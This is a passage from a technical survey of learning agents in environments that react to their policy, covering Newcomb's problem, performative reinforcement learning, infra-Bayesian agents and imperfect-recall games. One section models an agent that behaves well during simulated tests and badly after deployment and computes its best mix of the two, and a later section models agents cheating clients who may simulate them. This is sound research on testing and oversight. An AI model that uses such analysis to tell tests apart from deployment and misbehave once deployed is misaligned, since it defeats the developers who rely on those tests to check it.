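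The best policy in an NDP can also depend on where the agent starts, whereas an MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Parfit's Hitchhiker becomes an NDP with two states, the desert and the city, if the chance of getting from the desert to the city depends on whether the policy pays in the city. A hitchhiker who starts in the desert should have a policy of paying, and one who starts in the city should not pay. With the earlier numbers, a hitchhiker who might start in either state should pay if her chance of starting in the desert is more than about 1 in 48,000.

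Finally, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the policy's probability p of one-boxing is above 0. The value is then 15 − 5p for every p above 0. One-boxing with probability 0.01 is worth 14.95 and with probability 0.001 it is worth 14.995, but with probability 0 the box is empty and the value drops to 5. Every policy with p above 0 is worse than one with a smaller positive p, so no policy is optimal.

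The sudden drop at p = 0 causes this. If T and R are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the policy changes them as little as desired, then the value is continuous. The policies form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum, so an optimal policy exists. Bell and colleagues argue that continuity is realistic even when the environment has the source code, because extracting exact probabilities from code may be infeasible, and estimating them from samples makes the response continuous. For example, if a predictor runs the policy 100 times and fills the box when any run one-boxes, the best p is about 0.052, with a value of 14.69.

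### Ratifiable policies

In an NDP, the action values that Q-learning estimates depend on the policy the learner is following. Let q(a | s, π) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following π, in an environment that responds to π throughout. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability in a state has the highest q in that state. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if it still looks best given that the agent has made it.

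Bell and colleagues consider learners that in the limit take only the actions they rate highest, and whose ratings become accurate if the policy converges. Such a learner's policy can converge only to one that is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise the learner would eventually rate a better action higher and switch to it. Q-learning and SARSA meet these conditions in continuous NDPs if they never stop exploring and use suitable learning rates. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can therefore converge only to two-boxing, which earns half the achievable reward.

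If a learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. The learner could then settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer tries two-boxing. For the same reason, it could settle on always staying in Damascus. Some optimal policies don't meet even this weaker condition. Bell and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives 1 more reward than the other, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of taking the better action. The optimal policy has p = 0.505, so it takes the worse action almost half the time.

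Every continuous NDP has at least one ratifiable policy. The proof assigns to each policy π the set of policies that use only actions that are best given π. These sets are convex and the map from policies to sets has a closed graph, so by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem some policy belongs to its own set. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. If Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, no policy is ratifiable, because the city Death doesn't go to is always the better choice, though choosing each city with probability 1/2 is still optimal.

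In the table below, the coordination game is between the agent and a copy that follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, an agent who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

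| Problem | Optimal policy (value) | Ratifiable policies (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box (10) | Always two-box (5) |
| Death in Damascus | Even mix (5) | Even mix (5) |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 (6.67) | The same (6.67) |
| Coordination with a copy | Always A (2) | Always A (2), always B (1), A with probability 1/3 (0.67) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move (0) | Even mix (−3) |

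Ratifiability is therefore a poor guide to how good a policy is. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one. Always playing rock does better because it always draws, but it is not ratifiable, since the agent would rather play paper against an opponent who plays rock.

Kakutani's theorem also gives no efficient way to find a ratifiable policy. In a symmetric game between an agent and its copy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

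### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy agent, like the one in the whisky gridworld, explores at a small rate ε. If it keeps exploring, it can't converge in Death in Damascus, because it never mixes evenly between the two cities. It may spend half its time in each city over the long run, but this doesn't help, because Death predicts its current policy, which has a value of only about 0.2 when ε = 0.01.

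A softmax agent can mix actions because it takes each one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a "temperature" that gradually falls towards zero. Bell and colleagues tested this agent on asymmetric Death in Damascus for 5,000 steps, with at least 20,000 runs for each of many cooling schedules. It reliably converged to the optimal policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but they note that convergence was often slow given how simple the problems were.

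Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy converge. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, each of three actions gives more reward when the policy is more likely to take the next action in a cycle. Near the even mix, where all three actions are equally likely, each action also gives more reward when the policy is more likely to take that same action. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy, but an agent close to it learns to move away, because whichever action it slightly favours starts to look better. Bell and colleagues proved that in this problem, the policy of a softmax agent that explores forever while its temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges.

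In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, they found the same behaviour in simulations but couldn't prove it. An ε-greedy agent kept switching between moves, and each switch took longer than the last. They suspect that even the fraction of time it spends on each move never converges.

They proved a limit on such fractions for one-state problems. If an agent becomes nearly deterministic and its long-run fractions converge, then every action with a positive fraction must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0, so the agent can't approach the optimal 2:1 ratio by alternating between them.

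These failures come from rating actions one at a time. Bell and colleagues suggest that learners could predict the value of a whole policy instead, but leave open how practical this would be.

### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) uses nearly the same model. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP, M(π), with its own transitions and rewards. The policy π is performatively optimal if its return in M(π) is at least as high as the return of any other policy π′ in M(π′). It is performatively stable if no other policy would have a higher return in M(π).

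A policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable, because policy iteration would find no improving switch in M(π). Ratifiability is a notion of equilibrium, although Mandal and colleagues write that the model of Bell and colleagues doesn't lead to one.

Their example shows that a stable policy need not be optimal. An agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and action b gives 1/2 + εθ, for some ε below 1/4. As in Newcomb's problem, b is at least as good as a for any fixed θ, so always taking b is stable, with a reward of 1/2 per step. The optimal policy takes action a a quarter of the time, because this increases the reward for b enough to raise the average to 1/2 + ε/8. With ε = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy is worth 5.25 and the stable one 5.

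Mandal and colleagues use repeated retraining to find stable policies. The learner deploys a policy, observes the resulting MDP, computes a good policy for it, and repeats. A penalty of strength λ discourages policies that concentrate on a few states and actions, which keeps successive policies from jumping between extremes. Each round takes polynomial time because the environment stays fixed while the learner computes.

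The method provably converges if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in the policy. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this holds only if ε_p is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, even though a penalty of that size can already outweigh all the rewards. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so retraining may work in less favourable cases, but the proof covers only environments that hardly respond to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to a class of problems with many states, and also aims for stability.

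Optimal policies are harder to compute. If the environment contains another player who observes the policy and responds optimally, the agent has to find the best policy to commit to in a stochastic game, which Mandal and colleagues report is NP-hard. An NDP can also include people who respond irrationally, and game theory is less suited to modelling them.

### Reaching the optimal policy

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) gave what they describe as the first polynomial-time method that converges to the optimal policy instead of a stable one. The method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and measures the value of each after the environment has responded. It repeats this for many random directions, uses the differences in value to estimate which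 way the value rises, and takes a small step that way.

In Newcomb's problem the value is 5 + 5p, so this method would move towards one-boxing, while Q-learning would move towards two-boxing. The methods differ because Chen and Huang let the environment respond to each policy before they evaluate it.

The number of deployments required grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many deployments. The guarantee also requires the environment to respond smoothly to changes in the policy, and every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency. If an agent can avoid damage completely, some policies never visit the damaged states, and this last condition fails unless the agent sometimes starts out damaged.

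The most restrictive condition is that the bonus for randomising, which Chen and Huang add to the reward, must be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy. This prevents the method from getting stuck at a poor local optimum, but it can reduce the reward the agent earns, as coordination with a copy shows. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its value is 3p² − 2p + 1, which has a local maximum of 1 at p = 0 and the true maximum of 2 at p = 1. An entropy bonus with a weight of at least 1.5 makes the combined objective concave, which removes the poor local maximum. At a weight of 1.5, the policy that maximises the combined objective chooses A with probability 0.91 and earns only 1.66 in actual reward.

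A condition like this is probably unavoidable, because finding the best policy against a copy of oneself is NP-hard in general. In a simulated environment, Chen and Huang's method did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted.

### Mixtures of policies

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops all assumptions about how the environment responds and studies what stability is still possible. The learner draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. This can help where no single stable policy exists. If Death always goes to the likelier city, the agent can draw with equal probability from two policies, one that stays in Damascus with probability 0.5 and one that stays with probability 0.49. It then averages 4.95, and no fixed policy would average more than 5 against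 the same movements of Death.

A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies produced. It is locally stable if no policy looks better when the learner considers only the first-order effects of changing its own. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always approaches local stability, even if the environment responds discontinuously. The algorithm repeatedly raises the probability of actions that did well, and does so faster in states that the policy visits often. After T deployments, with S states and A actions, the remaining gap is at most

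√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)².

With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 3.5 million deployments. The values in this example can be at most 10.

Global stability can be impossible. In Mandal's survival chain, the agent has to pass several stages, each with one safe action and one that may end the run. The same action is safe at every stage, and the environment sets which one it is to make the agent's policy do worse. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action ends the run with probability 0.2. Take a mixture of policies that choose almost evenly between the two actions, half leaning slightly toward one action and half toward the other, so that each action is safe half the time. This mixture survives about 35% of the time. In the same environments, always taking the same action would survive 55% of the time on average, with certainty when that action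 is safe and 11% of the time when it is not. Changing the choice at a single stage gains nothing on average, so the mixture is almost locally stable but far from globally stable. Mandal proves that every mixture leaves a global gap in such chains.

If the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed values, a similar algorithm reduces the global gap to γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this is 9, which guarantees almost nothing. Mandal says that learners that see only sampled runs cannot bring the gap below some positive value, but the proof covers only learners with a limited number of runs. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1, the limit is 83. The proof therefore shows that learners need more runs as the number of actions grows, but leaves open what they could achieve with runs beyond the limit.

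Neither kind of stability leads to one-boxing, because both compare policies without letting the environment respond to the alternative.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, compares whole policies by their worst case. It is meant for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Where the agent has probabilities, it averages over its uncertainty as usual. Where it has only a set of possible environments without probabilities, which is called "Knightian" uncertainty, it assumes the worst.

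Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning agent. For each policy in a finite list, the agent computes the lowest expected reward over the set of environments, then follows the policy with the highest such minimum. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their contribution to the expected reward as a constant, so its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

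In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing, and the predictor has accuracy α. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. It also found the optimal policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the coordination game.

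These successes don't depend on the worst-case reasoning. In Newcomb's problem the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared the values of whole policies would have made the same choice.

The worst-case rule matters in the trap bandit. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a chance of costing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world:

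| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had.

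The implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. Comparing policies from a list takes much more computation as the number of states grows. With ten states, two actions and eleven possible probabilities of choosing the first action in each state, the list has about 26 billion policies.

### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues use extended environments, which can run a copy of the agent. An NDP can respond to what the agent would do in its present situation if its latest observation were different. An extended environment can also respond to what the agent would do after a different history, including one that the agent's choices would never produce. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment can therefore earn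 different rewards in an extended one.

In one of their examples, a button appears on a quarter of the steps. The agent's reward is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. On the other steps, its reward is −1 if it would have pushed a button and 1 if it wouldn't have, whatever it actually does. Always pushing earns an average of −0.5 per step, and never pushing earns 0.5. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45, and three standard methods that use neural networks, DQN, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.47, −0.50 and −0.24. Like the learners in Newcomb's problem, they could learn from their rewards that pushing earned more whenever there was a button, but had no direct way to learn how much reward their policy lost them on the other steps.

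Alexander and colleagues use these environments to test agents, but don't offer a way to compute optimal policies. They propose measuring an agent's self-reflection by its average reward over all suitably behaved extended environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. No algorithm can compute the weights exactly, so a tester has to pick a set of examples.

The compute needed to run an example depends on which hypothetical histories it uses. To reward an agent for acting as if all its past rewards had been zero, the environment can train one copy of the agent alongside it and update the copy once per step. Rewarding the agent for acting as if its history had happened in reverse takes far more compute. Each new event belongs at the start of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a new copy from the beginning at every step, which adds up to about five billion training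 updates over 100,000 steps.

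## How hard is it to choose well when the agent is copied, simulated or made to forget?

In the coordination game with a copy, one policy chooses both players' actions, and in an extended environment the agent's policy also determines what its simulated copies do. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat this as a problem of memory. If two copies of a program act in different places and neither knows what the other did, the pair is equivalent to one agent that acts twice and forgets its first action before taking the second. The same is true of an agent that someone simulates before letting it act, because the real agent doesn't know what its simulated copy did.

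Game theorists say that such an agent has imperfect recall, meaning that at some point it lacks information it had earlier. An agent is absentminded if it can't even tell whether it has faced the same decision before. Software can forget according to fixed rules, which people rarely do. One of Tewolde and colleagues' examples is a driving assistant that takes over when a person makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is, although it isn't allowed to store information about them. A team whose members have separate observations, as in a Dec-POMDP, can also be modelled as a single agent with imperfect recall.

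An agent that can't see the full state, as in a POMDP, never needs to randomise if it remembers its history. Randomising can help when an agent forgets, or when its copies can't communicate. Suppose a company installs a recommendation program on many phones that can't communicate during the day. If the program always makes the same choice, every phone shows the same content and the company learns very little. Choosing at random lets the phones show different content while following the same policy.

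A decision point is a set of situations that the agent can't tell apart, so a policy has to use the same action probabilities in all of them. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the actions and chance events that lead to it. If the agent takes an action with probability p at a decision point and the outcome requires that action on three visits, the product contains p³. The policy's value is the sum of each outcome's reward times its probability, so it is a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities.

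### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver passes two motorway exits that look the same, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the value of his policy is

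V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value reaches its maximum of 4/3. The best policy is therefore to randomize, even though the driver has no opponent to deceive. If he could remember passing the first exit, he would get 4.

The same calculation applies to a program that runs on two computers in turn, where the second copy runs only if the first chooses to continue. The calculation is easy because it has only one unknown probability. With many possible actions, finding the maximum can be very hard, even if the agent acts only twice.

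### Finding a clique

Suppose an agent picks a vertex of a graph, forgets its choice and picks again. It earns 1 if an edge connects the two vertices and 0 otherwise. If it picks vertex i with probability xᵢ each time, the value of its policy is the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all ordered pairs of vertices i and j joined by an edge.

For example, take a triangle with vertices A, B and C, and a fourth vertex D whose only edge goes to C. An agent that always picks the same vertex earns nothing, because no vertex has an edge to itself. Picking each of the four vertices with probability 1/4 is worth 1/2. Picking A, B and C with probability 1/3 each is worth 2/3, because the agent fails only when it picks the same vertex twice.

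No policy does better, by a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them. If the largest clique in a graph has w vertices, the highest possible value is 1 − 1/w. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a policy uses two vertices with no edge between them, such as A and D. The value has no term that multiplies their probabilities together, so shifting probability from one to the other changes it at a constant rate. Shifting everything to one of the two therefore loses nothing. Repeating this leaves a policy that uses only the vertices of a clique.
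2. In a clique of k vertices, the agent fails only when its two picks coincide. This has probability Σxᵢ², which is smallest when all k probabilities are equal, and is then 1/k.

In the example, the uniform policy has a value of 0.5. Shifting D's probability to A raises the value to 0.625, and then equalising the probabilities of A, B and C raises it to 0.667.

Finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the agent has only one decision point, which it visits twice, and there are no chance events. The proof encodes a graph as a decision problem in which some policy is worth at least 1 − 1/k exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices, and deciding whether such a clique exists is NP-complete. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves NP-hardness under the same restrictions by a different reduction.

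Allowing a small error doesn't remove the difficulty. A fully polynomial approximation scheme is an algorithm that comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. In a graph with n vertices, the best values for different clique sizes are more than 1/n² apart, so approximating the optimum to within 1/(3n²) would give the size of the largest clique. Such a scheme would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time. In a 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues used a deeper theorem about cliques to prove that no such scheme exists unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average.

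The graph problem can still be solved approximately in polynomial time. A clique of ten vertices is already worth 0.9, so a planner can come within 0.1 of the optimum by checking every set of up to ten vertices. With many decision points, even an approximate solution is hard to find. Suppose the agent is given a randomly chosen clause of a logical formula, such as "x or y or not z". It must say whether each of the three variables is true, but it forgets each answer before giving the next. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. An agent with a memory could adapt its last answer to the first two, but a forgetful agent can be certain of success only if one assignment satisfies every clause.

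Random answers satisfy such a clause with probability 7/8. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas for which the agent can always succeed from formulas for which it can succeed with probability only slightly above 7/8. The problem therefore remains NP-hard for any fixed error below 1/8.

### Testing an agent in simulation

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who tests an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. The test works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested.

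In one of their examples, the agent earns 10 for behaving badly after deployment and 1 for behaving well. The developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. An agent that fails any test earns nothing. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its value is

V(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first factor is the probability of deployment, and the second is the expected reward after deployment. Always behaving well has a value of 1, and always behaving badly has a value of 2. The optimal policy behaves well with probability about 0.553 and has a value of 2.43. Under this policy, the developer deploys the agent 48% of the time, and the agent behaves badly in slightly under half of those cases.

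More tests make the agent behave well more often. If the developer always runs n tests, the value is gⁿ(10 − 9g), and the best g is 10n/(9n + 9) or 1, whichever is smaller. The agent's best policy is to behave well 74% of the time with two tests and always with nine, even though it would prefer to misbehave.

In the version with up to two tests, the exact optimal probability is (31 + √826)/108, which is irrational, so the class ∃ℝ is relevant again. Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan proved in 2020 that deciding whether some policy achieves an exact target value is ∃ℝ-complete, according to the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. If the answer may be wrong when the best achievable value is just below the target, the problem is NP-complete, because a policy with rounded probabilities can serve as the proof.

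Hardness for ∃ℝ is possible because forgetful agents can represent any polynomial. For example, an agent can represent 2x²y − 3xyz with three decisions, at which it says "yes" with probabilities x, y and z. A coin flip chooses one of the two terms. For the first term, the agent makes the x decision twice and the y decision once, and earns 4 if it says "yes" every time. For the second, it makes each of the three decisions once, and loses 6 if it says "yes" every time. Each term comes up half the time, so the expected reward equals the polynomial.

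### Causal and evidential equilibria

Because optimal policies are hard to find, researchers also study policies that the agent would have no reason to change when it reaches a decision point. Whether it has a reason depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers changing only its current action and assumes that it follows its old policy on all other visits. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its current choice as evidence about the others, so it assumes that it makes the same change on every visit to that decision point.

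The agent also needs to judge which situation it is probably in, a question philosophers discuss through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a hidden coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers waking before. "Thirders" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since a third of all awakenings follow heads. "Halvers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake either way.

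Suppose the driver's policy is to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so a thirder assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. Under causal decision theory, exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 2 if he is at the first exit, since he may still get home, and 1 if he is at the second, which averages to 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two options are worth the same, so he has no reason to change his policy.

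Under evidential decision theory, the same thirder would want to switch to continuing with probability 1/3, which would lower the value of his policy from 4/3 to 1. An evidential driver who uses a form of halving avoids this mistake because he rates each new policy by 4p − 3p², as he would have before setting out. Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with halving. They call a policy that the agent has no reason to change a causal equilibrium under the first pairing and an evidential equilibrium under the second.

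Every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse holds. In the simulation test, always behaving badly is a causal equilibrium. Weighted by how often each situation occurs, behaving well just once would gain the agent 1.6 in the first test and lose it 1.8 after deployment. The agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it expects a net loss of 0.2 and has no reason to change. The policy isn't an evidential equilibrium, because behaving well 55% of the time on every visit would raise the agent's value from 2 to 2.43.

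Like the ratifiable policies of Newcomblike problems, causal equilibria use only actions that are best given the policy. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of the value polynomial. At a KKT point, no small change to the policy improves its value to first order, that is, in proportion to the size of the change. A small change in p slightly alters the agent's behaviour on every visit, but to first order its effect is the sum of the effects of altering each visit separately, and these separate changes are exactly the ones causal decision theory considers.

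Gradient descent can therefore find causal equilibria. The table gives the single-agent complexity results that Tewolde and colleagues summarised in 2024. A polynomially small error is one such as 1/n, and an exponentially small error is one such as 2⁻ⁿ. The results for evidential equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each decision point.

| Aim | Polynomially small error | Exponentially small error |
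|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| Find a causal equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

CLS is contained in PLS and is probably smaller, so causal equilibria are probably easier to find. The difference in difficulty is larger without the limit on actions. If an agent has only one decision point, as in the clique example, every evidential equilibrium is optimal, so finding one is as hard as finding an optimal policy. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if the agent is never absentminded, because it then visits each decision point at most once.

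The CLS result depends on how one measures the gain from a change. The 2023 paper measures it from the moment the agent reaches the decision point, and proves membership in CLS only for problems with a known lower limit on how often the agent gets there. The 2024 paper measures the gain from the start, so an improvement at a rarely visited decision point adds little to the total, and the restriction is no longer necessary.

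Both kinds of equilibrium can be much worse than an optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at one decision point and then at another, where it has forgotten its first choice. It earns 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and less than either if its choices differ. Always choosing left is an equilibrium of both kinds, because changing only one of the choices reduces the reward. This would still be true if choosing right twice earned a million. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for both kinds.

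Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computation. An easy search helps only if it finds good policies, which the complexity results don't guarantee.

### When forgetting does no harm

Some kinds of forgetting leave the problem easy. An agent has A-loss recall if it only ever forgets which actions it took at earlier decision points. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) describe A-loss recall as the largest class of imperfect-recall problems previously known to be solvable in polynomial time.

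Problems in this class are easy because an agent that isn't absentminded always has a deterministic optimal policy. Such a policy fixes every action in advance, so an agent that has forgotten an earlier action can work it out from the policy. It therefore does as well as an agent with perfect memory, whose problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree of possible histories.

Gimbert and colleagues illustrate the limits of this class with a team game. Someone rolls a three-sided die with faces 0, 1 and 2. Alice chooses heads or tails, then Bob does the same without seeing her choice. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If neither sees the die, the team has A-loss recall, because it forgets only Alice's choice between the two moves. Their best strategy is to match, which wins two times out of three.

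If Alice learns whether the die shows 2 but Bob doesn't, the team also forgets an observation, so it no longer has A-loss recall. But neither player sees the other's choice, so Bob could just as well move first. The team then forgets only his choice, and the problem is easy again. Gimbert and colleagues show that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether such reordering works. They also prove that every problem without absentmindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, though the equivalent may be exponentially larger. This is as one would expect, since deciding whether a policy can reach a target value is NP-complete even without absentmindedness.

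Choosing well is also manageable for an absentminded agent with few actions in total. An algorithm in the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues takes time roughly proportional to (mN)^(m²), where m is the number of actions over all decision points and N is the number of nodes in the tree. This is polynomial in N for fixed m. A driver on a road with a thousand identical exits has only two actions, so the exponent is 4, but it rises to 100 for an agent with ten actions.

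### How well do algorithms do in practice?

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 problems with up to 23 million nodes. Twenty are simulation tests, some with several scenarios or rounds of deployment, and 18 are random trees. In the other 23, the agent must find hidden groups in a network while forgetting every candidate who turns out to be unsuitable, as privacy rules might require. On a grid, this is a game of battleships in which the player remembers hits but not misses.

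Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for a provably optimal policy. The other methods, including gradient descent, look for causal equilibria. AMSGrad is a variant of gradient descent that adapts its steps to earlier gradients. Regret matching needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action looked than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The RM⁺ version resets negative totals to zero after each step.

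On the driver's problem, starting from p = 1/2, RM⁺ moves to 1, 0.2, 0.656 and then 0.664, which is close to 2/3. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 also moves to 1, but then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With a step size of 0.1, it converges steadily.

The table below gives results for five of the eight methods tested. For Gurobi, "finished" means it proved its policy optimal, while the other methods only had to come very close to satisfying the KKT conditions. The time limit was four hours for most problems and twelve for the three largest network problems.

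| Method | Finished | Found the best value of any method | Average rank for speed (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% | 8.0 |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% | 5.1 |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% | 3.4 |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% | 2.8 |
| RM⁺ | 90% | 70% | 2.7 |

On a simulation test with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes, while RM⁺ solved it in under three seconds. On a test with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi had reached a value of 6.41 after four hours, while all the other methods found 8.54 within about four minutes.

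Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Their results support this for plain gradient descent but less clearly for AMSGrad, which finished more often than any other method. AMSGrad had an advantage because they ran it with 27 combinations of settings and reported only the best. It also sometimes finished sooner but with a lower value. On a network problem with 2.2 million nodes, it reached 15.87 in 23 minutes, while regret matching reached 16.36 in more than two hours.

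The faster methods often found optimal policies even though they look only for equilibria. They matched Gurobi on every simulation test and network problem that Gurobi finished. They did worse on random trees, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. On one tree with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi proved after more than an hour that the optimal value was 1.00, but none of the faster methods got above 0.97. The good results on the other problems may therefore depend on the structure of those problems.

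Regret matching and gradient descent can each fail completely. Suppose an agent acts four times without remembering its earlier actions, and earns 16 only if it chooses A twice and then B twice. If it chooses A with probability x each time, its expected reward is 16x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 1 when x = 1/2. Unless regret matching starts exactly there, its first step moves x to 0 or 1. It then stays there with an expected reward of 0, because changing any single action would still earn nothing. Gradient descent finds the optimum in this example if it starts close enough, but Tewolde and colleagues give another example where it gets stuck and regret matching succeeds. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues have since proved that a version of RM⁺, a variant of regret matching, always converges to an approximate KKT point, while ordinary regret matching can take exponential time.

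### When the simulator also has a choice

The benchmark fixes in advance how often the developer runs a test. In 2023, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced simulation games, in which one player can decide whether to simulate another.

Suppose a client can hire an agent. If the agent then cooperates, both get 1. If it cheats, it gets 2 and the client loses 1. Both get 0 if the client doesn't hire it. A hired agent does better by cheating, so the client doesn't hire it. Now let the client pay 0.1 for a simulation that shows exactly what the agent will do. In one equilibrium, the agent cheats 10% of the time, and the client simulates it half the time and otherwise hires it without checking. The client gets 0.8 on average and the agent gets 1, so both are better off. Never hiring is still an equilibrium.

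This relies on the simulated agent using the same random numbers as the real one. If the real agent draws new ones, the simulation shows only what the agent might have done. In equilibrium the client already knows how likely the agent is to cheat, so the simulation provides no useful information and the client won't pay for it. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues studied the problem of unpredictable randomisation in 2025.

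The client can avoid this problem by committing to run one simulation every time and to hire the agent only if the simulated copy cooperates. An agent that cooperates with probability g then earns g(2 − g) on average. This is highest when the agent always cooperates, in which case the client gets 0.9. The commitment has to be binding, because once the agent always cooperates, the client would rather skip the simulation and save the 0.1.

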